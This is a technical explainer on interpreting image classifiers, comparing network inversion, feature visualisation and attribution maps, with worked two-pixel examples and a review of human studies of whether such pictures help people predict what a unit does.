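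To fix this, they train a second classifier to read the label from z_n, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes all the information about the label into the scores. The invertible network's error on the images without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. On ordinary digits, changing z_n now altered the handwriting but not the digit.

### Why robust networks give recognisable inversions

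Adversarial training was designed to protect networks against small malicious changes, but it also changes their pre-images. For each training image x with label y, it finds the small change δ that most increases the network's error L, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

min_θ E[max L_θ(x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over the training data and ε limits the size of the change. The result is called a robust network.

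Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted the last layer before the class scores in a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it, without a regulariser, until its activations in that layer matched those of a target image. The result still looked like the starting photograph when they used the standard network, but resembled the target when they used the robust one. The robust network gave this resemblance even for kinds of objects that were absent from its training data.

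Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed people an inverted image and asked whether it looked more like the target photograph or the noise the search started from. Participants chose the photograph 99.5% of the time when the image was made by inverting a robust ResNet50, and 5.3% of the time when it was made by inverting a standard one.

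Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robust networks have better features. People do not notice small changes to an image, so a network trained to ignore them too should rely on features closer to those that people use. Feather and colleagues' results partly support this. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people and to other networks, while training with random changes of the same size did not. However, metamers from late stages of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

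The other reading is that robust networks have gradients better suited to the search. Suppose an image has two values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every real photograph. A standard network computes x₁ + 10x₂ and a robust one computes x₁ + 0.1x₂, so they agree on all photographs. The photograph (10, 0) has the code 10. If we invert that code by gradient descent from (0, 0), we reach about (0.1, 1.0) with the standard network and (9.9, 1.0) with the robust one. The robust network's reconstruction is much closer to the original, although both networks use x₁ in exactly the same way on photographs.

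The example also reproduces another of Engstrom and colleagues' findings. When they limited how far the search could move from its starting image, a small move was enough to match a standard network's code, but matching a robust network's code required a move much larger than ε. In the example, the search moves a distance of about 1 for the standard network and 10 for the robust one.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this reading precise. They treat real images as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Adding weak random noise u changes a network's output f by about ∇f · u. If each entry of u has variance σ², the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². Noise pointing off the surface contributes σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient pointing off it. The share of the network's sensitivity that comes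 from unnatural changes is therefore

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

This is also the share of the gradient that points away from real images, which is 99% for the standard network in the example and 1% for the robust one. If a network barely reacts to unnatural changes, then, following its gradients moves the search along real images.

The two readings are compatible. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of every class, has gradients confined to the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. A network could therefore get better gradients by learning better features.

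Standard networks' metamers may look like noise because of the networks' codes or because of the gradient search used to make the images. Methods that do not use the network's gradients can help separate these explanations. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) trained simple decoders and got better reconstructions from robust codes than from standard ones, which suggests that the codes themselves differ. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for a standard network's late-layer invariances without gradients. Other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though these images were further from the original photographs. So gradient search is partly why standard metamers look like noise, but I think the codes also contribute.

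Nanda and colleagues show how much an inverted image's resemblance to its target depends on the search method. They inverted the same networks without a regulariser, with one that favours natural-looking images, and with an "adversarial" one that pushes the image away from the target's appearance while matching its code. The table shows how often the result was closer to the target than to the starting noise, according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity.

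| Network (training data) | No regulariser | Natural-looking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Robust ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Standard ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 63% | 79% | 0% |

LPIPS ranks networks much as people do, but it gives the robust ImageNet networks worse scores than people do. Many of these figures also vary widely with the version of LPIPS used. The last column exaggerates the problem, because the adversarial search directly optimises LPIPS and people did not rate its images. Even so, some of those images looked nothing like the target. Robust networks still have unnatural pre-images, just as (0, 100) is a pre-image of the code 10 in the two-value example, but gradient descent from an ordinary starting point does not reach them.

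Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation, among 25 adversarially trained networks, between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that robust classifiers are more vulnerable than standard ones to changes that alter an image's meaning but not the network's output. This happens because a network trained to ignore all small changes also ignores those that affect the meaning.

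The clearer pictures from a robust network do not explain what a standard network does, because the two are different networks. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, the robust ResNet50 classified 62.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the standard one.

### How far a code can move

Metamers are many images with one code. Onoo and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which many codes lead back to one image. If π is a procedure that turns a code h into an image, they define the readout representation of an image s as

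{h : π(h) = s},

the set of all codes from which π recovers s. In practice they allow a small error. The definition depends on what one can recover from a code, not on which image produced it, so it also covers codes that no image produces.

Their noise experiments measured how far this set extends. VGG19's early codes withstood damage of more than 0.7, which corresponds to noise with over ten times the variance of the code itself. Redundancy makes this possible. If a layer copied one pixel value to 100 units and each copy received independent noise with a variance of 10, averaging the copies would reduce the error variance to 0.1, and inversion benefits from redundancy in a similar way.

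The network's next layer may not average out the noise in this way. Passing the damaged codes through the rest of the network and checking the labels would show whether the network can also tolerate damage that inversion recovers from.

The size of the set also depends on π. For images of random noise, the size was zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues take this as a sign that size reflects how well the network has learned to handle an image. A simpler explanation is that their generator favours smooth images and so has trouble producing noise. Nanda and colleagues had the same difficulty with regularisers that remove fine detail. VGG19's first layer computes about 20 numbers for every pixel value, so it is unlikely to have lost the noise.

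CLIP is a clearer case of the method failing. When Onoo and colleagues inverted it, the result was often a single plain colour, whichever layer they used. CLIP's final output easily distinguishes most photographs from a plain colour, and it depends on the image only through those layers, so their codes must contain more than the reconstructions show. The same method worked well on the early and middle layers of DINOv2, which is also a vision transformer, so the architecture alone does not prevent inversion.

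### Recoverable and used information

Recovering information from a network's code does not show that the network uses it. In Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network, the part of the code called z_n has no influence on the network's answer. Yet after standard training on digits, a new classifier that received only z_n identified the digits more accurately than the network's own scores did. Anyone who inverted the full code would therefore find information about the digit in z_n that the network does not use.

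Each result therefore needs a different check.

| Result | What it leaves open | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The method recovers a detail | The detail may come from the prior | Change the detail in the photograph and see whether the reconstruction changes with it |
| The method fails to recover a detail | The method may be at fault | Run the reconstruction through the network and compare its code with the target |
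| The code contains a detail | Later layers may not use it | Change the detail in the code and see whether the output changes |

In the second case, a large distance between the codes means the search failed or the decoder used the code poorly. If CLIP gave the plain-colour images codes far from the target, those images would not show what CLIP retains. If the codes match exactly, the layer cannot distinguish the two images, whatever method produced them. An approximate match is weaker evidence, because the remaining difference may carry the missing detail, much as small differences in AlexNet's class scores carry colour and layout. One can test for this by training a classifier to detect the detail from the codes of many such pairs.

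Of these checks, only changing the code directly tests whether the network uses the information, and Flovik's experiment with churches and petrol pumps did this. A large edit can disrupt the network just because no real image produces such a code, so its effect should be compared with that of a random edit of the same size. If the output does not change, the layer may hold another copy of the information. In the layer with 100 copies of a pixel value, silencing any one unit would change almost nothing, even if the next layer relied heavily on that value.

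## How feature visualisation and inversion differ from attribution maps

Researchers usually find out which parts of a photograph led a network to a particular output by computing an attribution map, which scores each pixel's contribution to that output. Attribution, feature visualisation and inversion all keep the network's weights fixed, and most versions rely on the same gradients. Attribution also keeps the image fixed, whereas the other two methods synthesise an image.

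| Method | Held fixed | Varied | Result | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One input and one output | Nothing, or the input along a set path | A score for each pixel | That output for that input |
| Activation maximisation | One unit or direction | The whole image | A synthetic image | The unit in general |
| Inversion | One target code | The whole image | One or more synthetic images | What a layer keeps of one photograph |

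*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) groups activation maximisation and inversion as methods that visualise a model overall rather than its predictions for specific images. This description fits activation maximisation but only partly fits inversion, which synthesises an image to match the network's representation of a specific photograph.

### One backward pass or many

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the class score S_c for both their class images and their attribution maps. For the attribution map, they compute w = ∂S_c/∂I once, at a photograph I₀. Close to I₀, the score is approximately linear,

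S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b,

so a pixel with a large entry in w has a strong effect on the score when it changes slightly. The map shows the size of that entry at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colours.

Making a class image uses the same kind of gradient as a gradient map, but computes it many times. The search starts from the average photograph and adds a small multiple of the gradient at that image. This first gradient is a gradient map of the average photograph with the signs kept. The search then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the step until something like an ostrich appears. If the score were linear, the gradient would never change, and the map and the class image would show the same pattern.

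Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. A map often marks only the most distinctive part of an object, so they extended the marked area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Their error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on category labels, without objects' outlines or positions.

### Seven methods on two pixels

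Suppose an image has only two pixels and a network computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. For the photograph x = (2, 1), f(x) = 10.

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | ∂f/∂xᵢ | (3, 4) |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ | (6, 4) |
| Integrated gradients from x′ = (0, 0) | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | (6, 4) |
| Grad-CAM | max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ) | (7, 3.5) |
| DeconvNet | The gradient, with a different rule at each ReLU | (3, 4), up to scale |
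| Activation maximisation | The x of length 1 with the highest f(x) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Inversion | Every x with f(x) = 10 | The line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, whose shortest point is (1.2, 1.6) |

Gradient times input ranks the first pixel higher, while activation maximisation ranks the second one higher. Both rankings are correct. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers f by 6 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 4, so the first pixel contributed more to the value of 10 for this photograph. But a unit of brightness adds more to f in the second pixel, so the pattern of a given length that maximises f is brighter there. If the photograph were (0, 2.5), f would still be 10 and gradient times input would change to (0, 10), but the visualisation would still be (0.6, 0.8).

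The gradient map is also an attribution map, yet here it agrees with the visualisation. It measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, whereas gradient times input measures how much each pixel contributed. Inversion does not rank the pixels. Its line contains (2, 1), (0, 2.5) and (−2, 4), so the value 10 does not determine which pixel was bright. The shortest point on the line has the same proportions as the visualisation only because choosing the shortest image is itself a prior.

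A visualisation of a non-linear unit can fail to explain a particular activation at all. For the toy unit with two maxima and the image (−1, 0), gradient times input is (0.8, 0), which correctly attributes the activation of 0.8 to an edge with the lighter side on the right. The visualisation with the highest activation is (1, 0), the opposite edge, which this image does not contain.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

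*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients because the gradient at the photograph can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Its example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient map and gradient times input both assign x an attribution of zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

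Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. The attributions of all the pixels always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

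The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0) in the two-pixel example, the attributions are (3, 4), which sum to 10 − 3 = 7 as they should but reverse the ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the fur of a black cat receives no credit.

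Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit either. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller value along the path. Another method from the economics of cost-sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

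### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

Grad-CAM works on the channels Aᵏ of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of on the pixels. It first computes a weight for each channel by averaging the gradient of the class score yᶜ over all Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative sums to zero, so the map shows only positive evidence for the class. The figures in the table treat the two pixels as two positions in one channel. Averaging replaces their separate weights, 3 and 4, with a single weight of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, so the map is 3.5 × (2, 1) = (7, 3.5).

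The map is also coarse, only 14 by 14 for the VGG network, but it depends clearly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class marks only that animal. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. For VGG-16, the localisation error for the top category was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from gradient maps.

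### Where DeconvNet gets its positions

Zeiler and Fergus trace an activation back to the pixels with DeconvNet (deconvolutional network). They used it to find that one channel responded to grass. They run a photograph through the network and record the position of each maximum at every max-pooling step. Then they set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one they are tracing, and work downwards. At each layer, they put the values back at the recorded positions, set negative values to zero and apply the layer's filters in reverse.

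Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing the gradient, except at the ReLUs. Let y be the input to a ReLU on the way up and R the signal that arrives from above on the way down. The gradient passes R on if y is positive, and DeconvNet passes it on if R is positive. A later method, guided backpropagation, requires both. For three units with y = (5, 2, −1) and R = (2, −3, 4), the three methods pass on:

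| Method | Signal passed down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3, 0) |
| DeconvNet | (2, 0, 4) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0, 0) |

DeconvNet pictures look like reconstructions from a layer's output, but they also use positions recorded during pooling. Suppose that a pooling step takes the maximum of (0, 7, 1, 2). The next layer receives only the 7, without its position. DeconvNet produces (0, 7, 0, 0) because it recorded the position. Inversion has only the 7, so (7, 0, 0, 0) is just as good a solution. A beak in the right place in a DeconvNet picture is therefore no evidence that the deep layer still encodes the beak's position. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, DeconvNet is about how a network arrives at an output, while inversion is about what information the output preserves.

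DeconvNet was still useful for finding faults. Its pictures of AlexNet's second layer contained artefacts caused by moving the first layer's filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the step to two pixels and the filter width from 11 to 7. The artefacts disappeared and classification improved.

### Testing maps on networks with random weights

A simple edge detector can outline a bird without using a network, so a neat outline in an attribution map doesn't show that the map depends on what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then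 compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. In the weight test, guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Such maps cannot help debug a network, because a broken network would produce almost the same map.

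In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The same thing happens in the two-pixel example. Replacing the weights (3, 4) with random weights (−4, 3) changes gradient times input from (6, 4) to (−8, 3). The first pixel now lowers the output, but its score is still the largest in absolute terms because its weight is multiplied by its brightness of 2. A black pixel scores zero under any weights, so a white digit on a black background always keeps its shape in the map.

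Plain gradients can trace edges too. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter has learned.

A method that fails the weight test is unsuitable for any task that depends on the trained weights, but passing is weak evidence in a method's favour. A map of pure noise generated from the weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed.

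### Why guided backpropagation returns the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved why guided backpropagation is so insensitive to the weights in a simple case. Their network has one convolutional layer with random filters wᵢ, a ReLU, and a random output weight Vᵢ for each filter at each position. For one patch y of the image, guided backpropagation adds up

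Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢ) wᵢ,

over only those filters for which wᵢ · y is positive. These filters all lie on the same side as y, and they are spread evenly around it. Their sideways parts cancel, so the sum points in the direction of y.

For example, among eight filters of length 1 spaced 45 degrees apart, three have a positive product with the patch (1, 1): (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1.71, 1.71), which is the same patch at a higher contrast. With many filters this happens for every patch, and together the patches rebuild approximately the whole photograph, whichever class score one starts from.

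The plain gradient also uses only the active filters, but it keeps the negative output weights. These are as common as the positive ones, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet drops the negative weights but uses all the filters, including those that point away from the patch, and also produces noise. If the network has max pooling, the recorded positions mostly belong to active filters, so DeconvNet too returns a rough copy of the photograph.

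Experiments supported this analysis. In a random convolutional network without pooling, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, DeconvNet did too. Small filters also matter, because a few hundred random filters can cover the directions of a small patch but not those of a whole image. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

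For trained networks, the argument relies on an approximation and on tests with VGG-16. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the recovery is only partial. Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet pictures.

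### How the criticisms stand now

Later studies confirmed part of the 2018 results and qualified the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested with an unmodified backward pass produces different maps when the network's weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome also depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good map and a bad map will both show that object. The paper therefore used images in which only one of several objects determined the label. On these, the gradient method and guided backpropagation both picked out the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

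This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation could not distinguish between the classes of a single trained network, because the 2021 test compared different networks. Training on such a task can teach the convolutional layers to ignore the irrelevant object, and guided backpropagation does depend on which patches those layers let through.

The result also depends on how the two maps are compared. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the weight test but leaves out structural similarity, citing a 2023 paper by Binder and colleagues. They found that such scores can stay misleadingly high because traces of the input survive when only the upper layers are random. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the weight test as a complementary check with known shortcomings, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists the test with shuffled labels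 among its standard measures. Researchers still use both tests, then, but no longer treat them as conclusive about a method.

The main alternative is to alter the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how much the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that the resulting scores depend on how large the altered regions are, what replaces them and which class's confidence one measures. Choosing a replacement raises the same problem as choosing a baseline in integrated gradients.

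In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report theirs along with the map. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since (3, 4) and (6, 4) both correctly describe the two-pixel network, but it makes a map hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it shows.

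Attribution is still widely used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as useful for debugging and for deciding what to investigate first, but insufficient for explaining the computation inside a network.

### Attribution to features that have pictures

An attribution map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network recognised there. Visualising a unit shows what it responds to, though attribution is still needed to tell whether the unit mattered for a given photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) combined the two methods by attributing a class score to the channels of a middle layer instead of to the pixels, and displaying a synthesised image for each channel.

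If x₁ and x₂ in the earlier two-pixel function are instead the activations of two channels, gradient times input gives the channels contributions of 6 and 4. If the first channel's synthesised image shows floppy ears and the second's shows fur, one can read the score of 10 as 6 from ears and 4 from fur.

Such a reading can go wrong because the layers above are not linear in a real network, which makes the contributions depend on the attribution method. The pictures may also mislead. For example, InceptionV1's channel 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so a large contribution from it would not show which of the two the network had detected.

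### Feature accentuation

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, take a different approach and start the search from the photograph itself. They look for an image x that maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ‖Φ(τ(x)) − Φ(τ(x₀))‖,

where a is the activation of the chosen unit, x₀ is the photograph, Φ is the code in an early layer, and τ is a random crop with some added noise, the same for both images. The first term exaggerates whatever excites the unit, and the second, borrowed from inversion, keeps the image close to the photograph in the network's own terms. A caricature, by contrast, exaggerates everything that a layer responds to at once. In the two-pixel example, one step of length 1 from (2, 1) leads to (2.6, 1.8), which raises f from 10 to 15.

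The layer used for Φ makes a large difference. When Hamblin and colleagues measured the distance in pixels, the search produced faint patterns all over the image. With a very deep layer, it added new objects unrelated to the photograph. With early layers, which worked best, it mainly changed details that already excited the unit.

Accentuation alone can still mislead. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the lowest-scoring classes in a photograph of an iguana, including "school bus". The image changed considerably, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in it. Conversely, a photograph that already shows a feature perfectly would not change. The researchers therefore use an attribution map as a mask to show the changes only where the original photograph excited the unit. They scale the map by the attributions of many other photographs, because scaling each map separately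 would make even negligible values look important.

The method is most useful for explaining mistakes. In one example, the network had labelled a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In a check that Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised for feature visualisation, accentuated images produced activations similar to those of real photographs of the class, but ordinary visualisations did not.

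Evidence that accentuation helps people is thin so far. Hamblin and colleagues chose photographs that strongly excited a unit but had quite different codes from its top dataset examples. Participants then picked which of two similar photographs would also excite the unit. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with dataset examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the last two, so the figures alone do not show that accentuated images work better than dataset examples.

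### Choosing a method

The right method depends on whether one is asking about an output, a unit or a layer.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which pixels contributed to this score? | Gradient times input, integrated gradients or, for rough regions, Grad-CAM |
| Which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly? | Gradient map |
| Would the output change without this region? | Covering the region and running the network again |
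| What excites this unit in general? | Feature visualisation, together with dataset examples |
| What excites this unit in this photograph? | Feature accentuation with an attribution mask |
| What has this layer kept of the photograph? | Inversion |

Zeiler and Fergus found a photograph for which two of these questions had different answers. They slid a grey square across a picture of a car and recorded the activation of the strongest channel in the fifth layer and the classifier's output. The channel responded most to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. Visualising that channel would have explained an activation that had little effect on the classification.

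## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit does?

Someone who has studied good pictures of a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. Researchers can test this directly, without asking whether the pictures look convincing. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

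The second term matters because people can often guess what a network responds to without an explanation. For example, they can guess that a classifier probably depends more on the dog in a photograph than on the lawn.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice task that most later experiments build on. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly excite one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it as little as possible. Between the two sets are two new photographs, the query images. One is among the ImageNet photographs that excite the channel most, and the other is among those that excite it least. The participant has to pick the one that excites the channel more, and guessing would be right 50% of the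 time.

The reference images were either synthetic, made with the Fourier method of 2017, or dataset examples, which Borowski and colleagues intended as a simple baseline. In their first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with dataset examples, and close to chance without any reference images. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with synthetic images, and were more confident.

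If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% to knowing it in 84%. The synthetic images did help, but the baseline was better.

Borowski and colleagues looked for conditions in which synthetic images would help as much as dataset examples. Channels that Olah and colleagues had hand-picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people who had worked with convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Both kinds of image helped less when participants saw fewer of them. With a single strongly exciting image, accuracy was 65% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a dataset example, which by the same formula means knowing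 the answer 30% and 46% of the time. Since papers often print one synthetic image per unit, these lower figures are probably closer to how well their readers can predict what a unit does.

### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to separate what excites a unit from what usually appears alongside it, but asking people to choose between two unrelated photographs hardly tests this. Someone who wrongly thinks that a bird detector responds to branches will still correctly pick the photograph of a bird on a branch.

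In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. They couldn't rely on general resemblance to the reference images, because both copies came from the same photograph.

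Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. With synthetic images, people were right 68% of the time, against 60% with no reference images. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with dataset examples, with a mixture of synthetic images and dataset examples, and with dataset examples blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Synthetic images therefore had no clear advantage over the other reference images, even though this task should have shown their supposed strength.

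The blurred photographs are the most puzzling case, because they highlight the part that matters and still didn't help more than the other aids. Perhaps many of the pairs were hard. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the unit, the photograph and how much of the activation came from the patch. If some pairs were nearly impossible to answer with any aid, they would have narrowed the differences between the aids.

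Fel and colleagues used a version of this task to evaluate MACO, which fixes how much fine and coarse detail an image contains. In a pilot with 42 people, they again put the second square wherever it left the activation highest. This was often on the background, and people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. In the main study, they instead put the second square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

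The main study analysed results from 174 participants and covered units for 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, or by 2.0 when a mask hid the less important areas of the picture. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right 79% of the time with MACO, or 75% with the masked version. The Fourier method did not differ significantly from showing no images, and the vision transformer was the hardest network to predict whichever aid people had.

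This experiment is the best evidence that a better way of synthesising images can help people more. But all the units it tested were class scores, which already have names. Telling participants that a unit stands for "hot dog" might have helped them just as much. The experiment provides no evidence about hidden units, which have no such labels. It also had no condition with dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO would beat them.

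### Nine networks and harder pairs

InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) is small by current standards. Larger networks might have clearer units, because they could give each feature its own unit instead of packing several into one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the original forced-choice task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and effort.

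Accuracy with dataset examples was around 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than dataset examples for all seven convolutional networks. Zimmermann and colleagues did not synthesise images for the two vision transformers, because they considered one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' method hard to justify. People were also poor at judging whether their answers with synthetic images were right. With dataset examples, confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this was true of two networks at most.

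The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a partial exception. Using synthetic images, people predicted how its units would respond significantly better than they did for the standard ResNet-50, and better than for any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the finding that inversions of robust networks are easier to recognise. Even for the robust network, though, dataset examples were much more helpful than synthetic images.

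These scores all come from the easiest possible pairs, with query images from the two ends of each unit's range. The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. When they drew the strongly exciting photograph from the 99th percentile, it still excited the unit more than 99% of ImageNet did, but accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and fell sharply with dataset examples. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, they tested only dataset examples, and accuracy fell further.

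A unit could respond to one thing when it is most active and to another at lower activations, in which case reference images chosen for the strongest activations wouldn't help people predict its weaker responses. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of a sample of units and found a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. This makes a sudden change in what a unit responds to less likely, but it doesn't exclude a gradual one like that in CLIP's Donald Trump unit. Either way, a person who has seen only the images that activate a unit most strongly knows little about what it does on most photographs.

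### A score without participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly exciting reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two query images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a query and a set of references, the estimated probability of a right answer is

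σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ is the sigmoid function and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. Suppose that q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.4 and 0.5. The expression in square brackets is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. It is positive, so the estimate is above 50%. A unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

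Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between this score and human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. When they averaged over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98 with dataset examples and 0.95 with synthetic images. They also used the score to predict which untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 people would find easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

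They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using dataset examples. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). In one ResNet-50, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined for most of the remaining training while accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that more complex detectors replaced early ones for colours and simple shapes.

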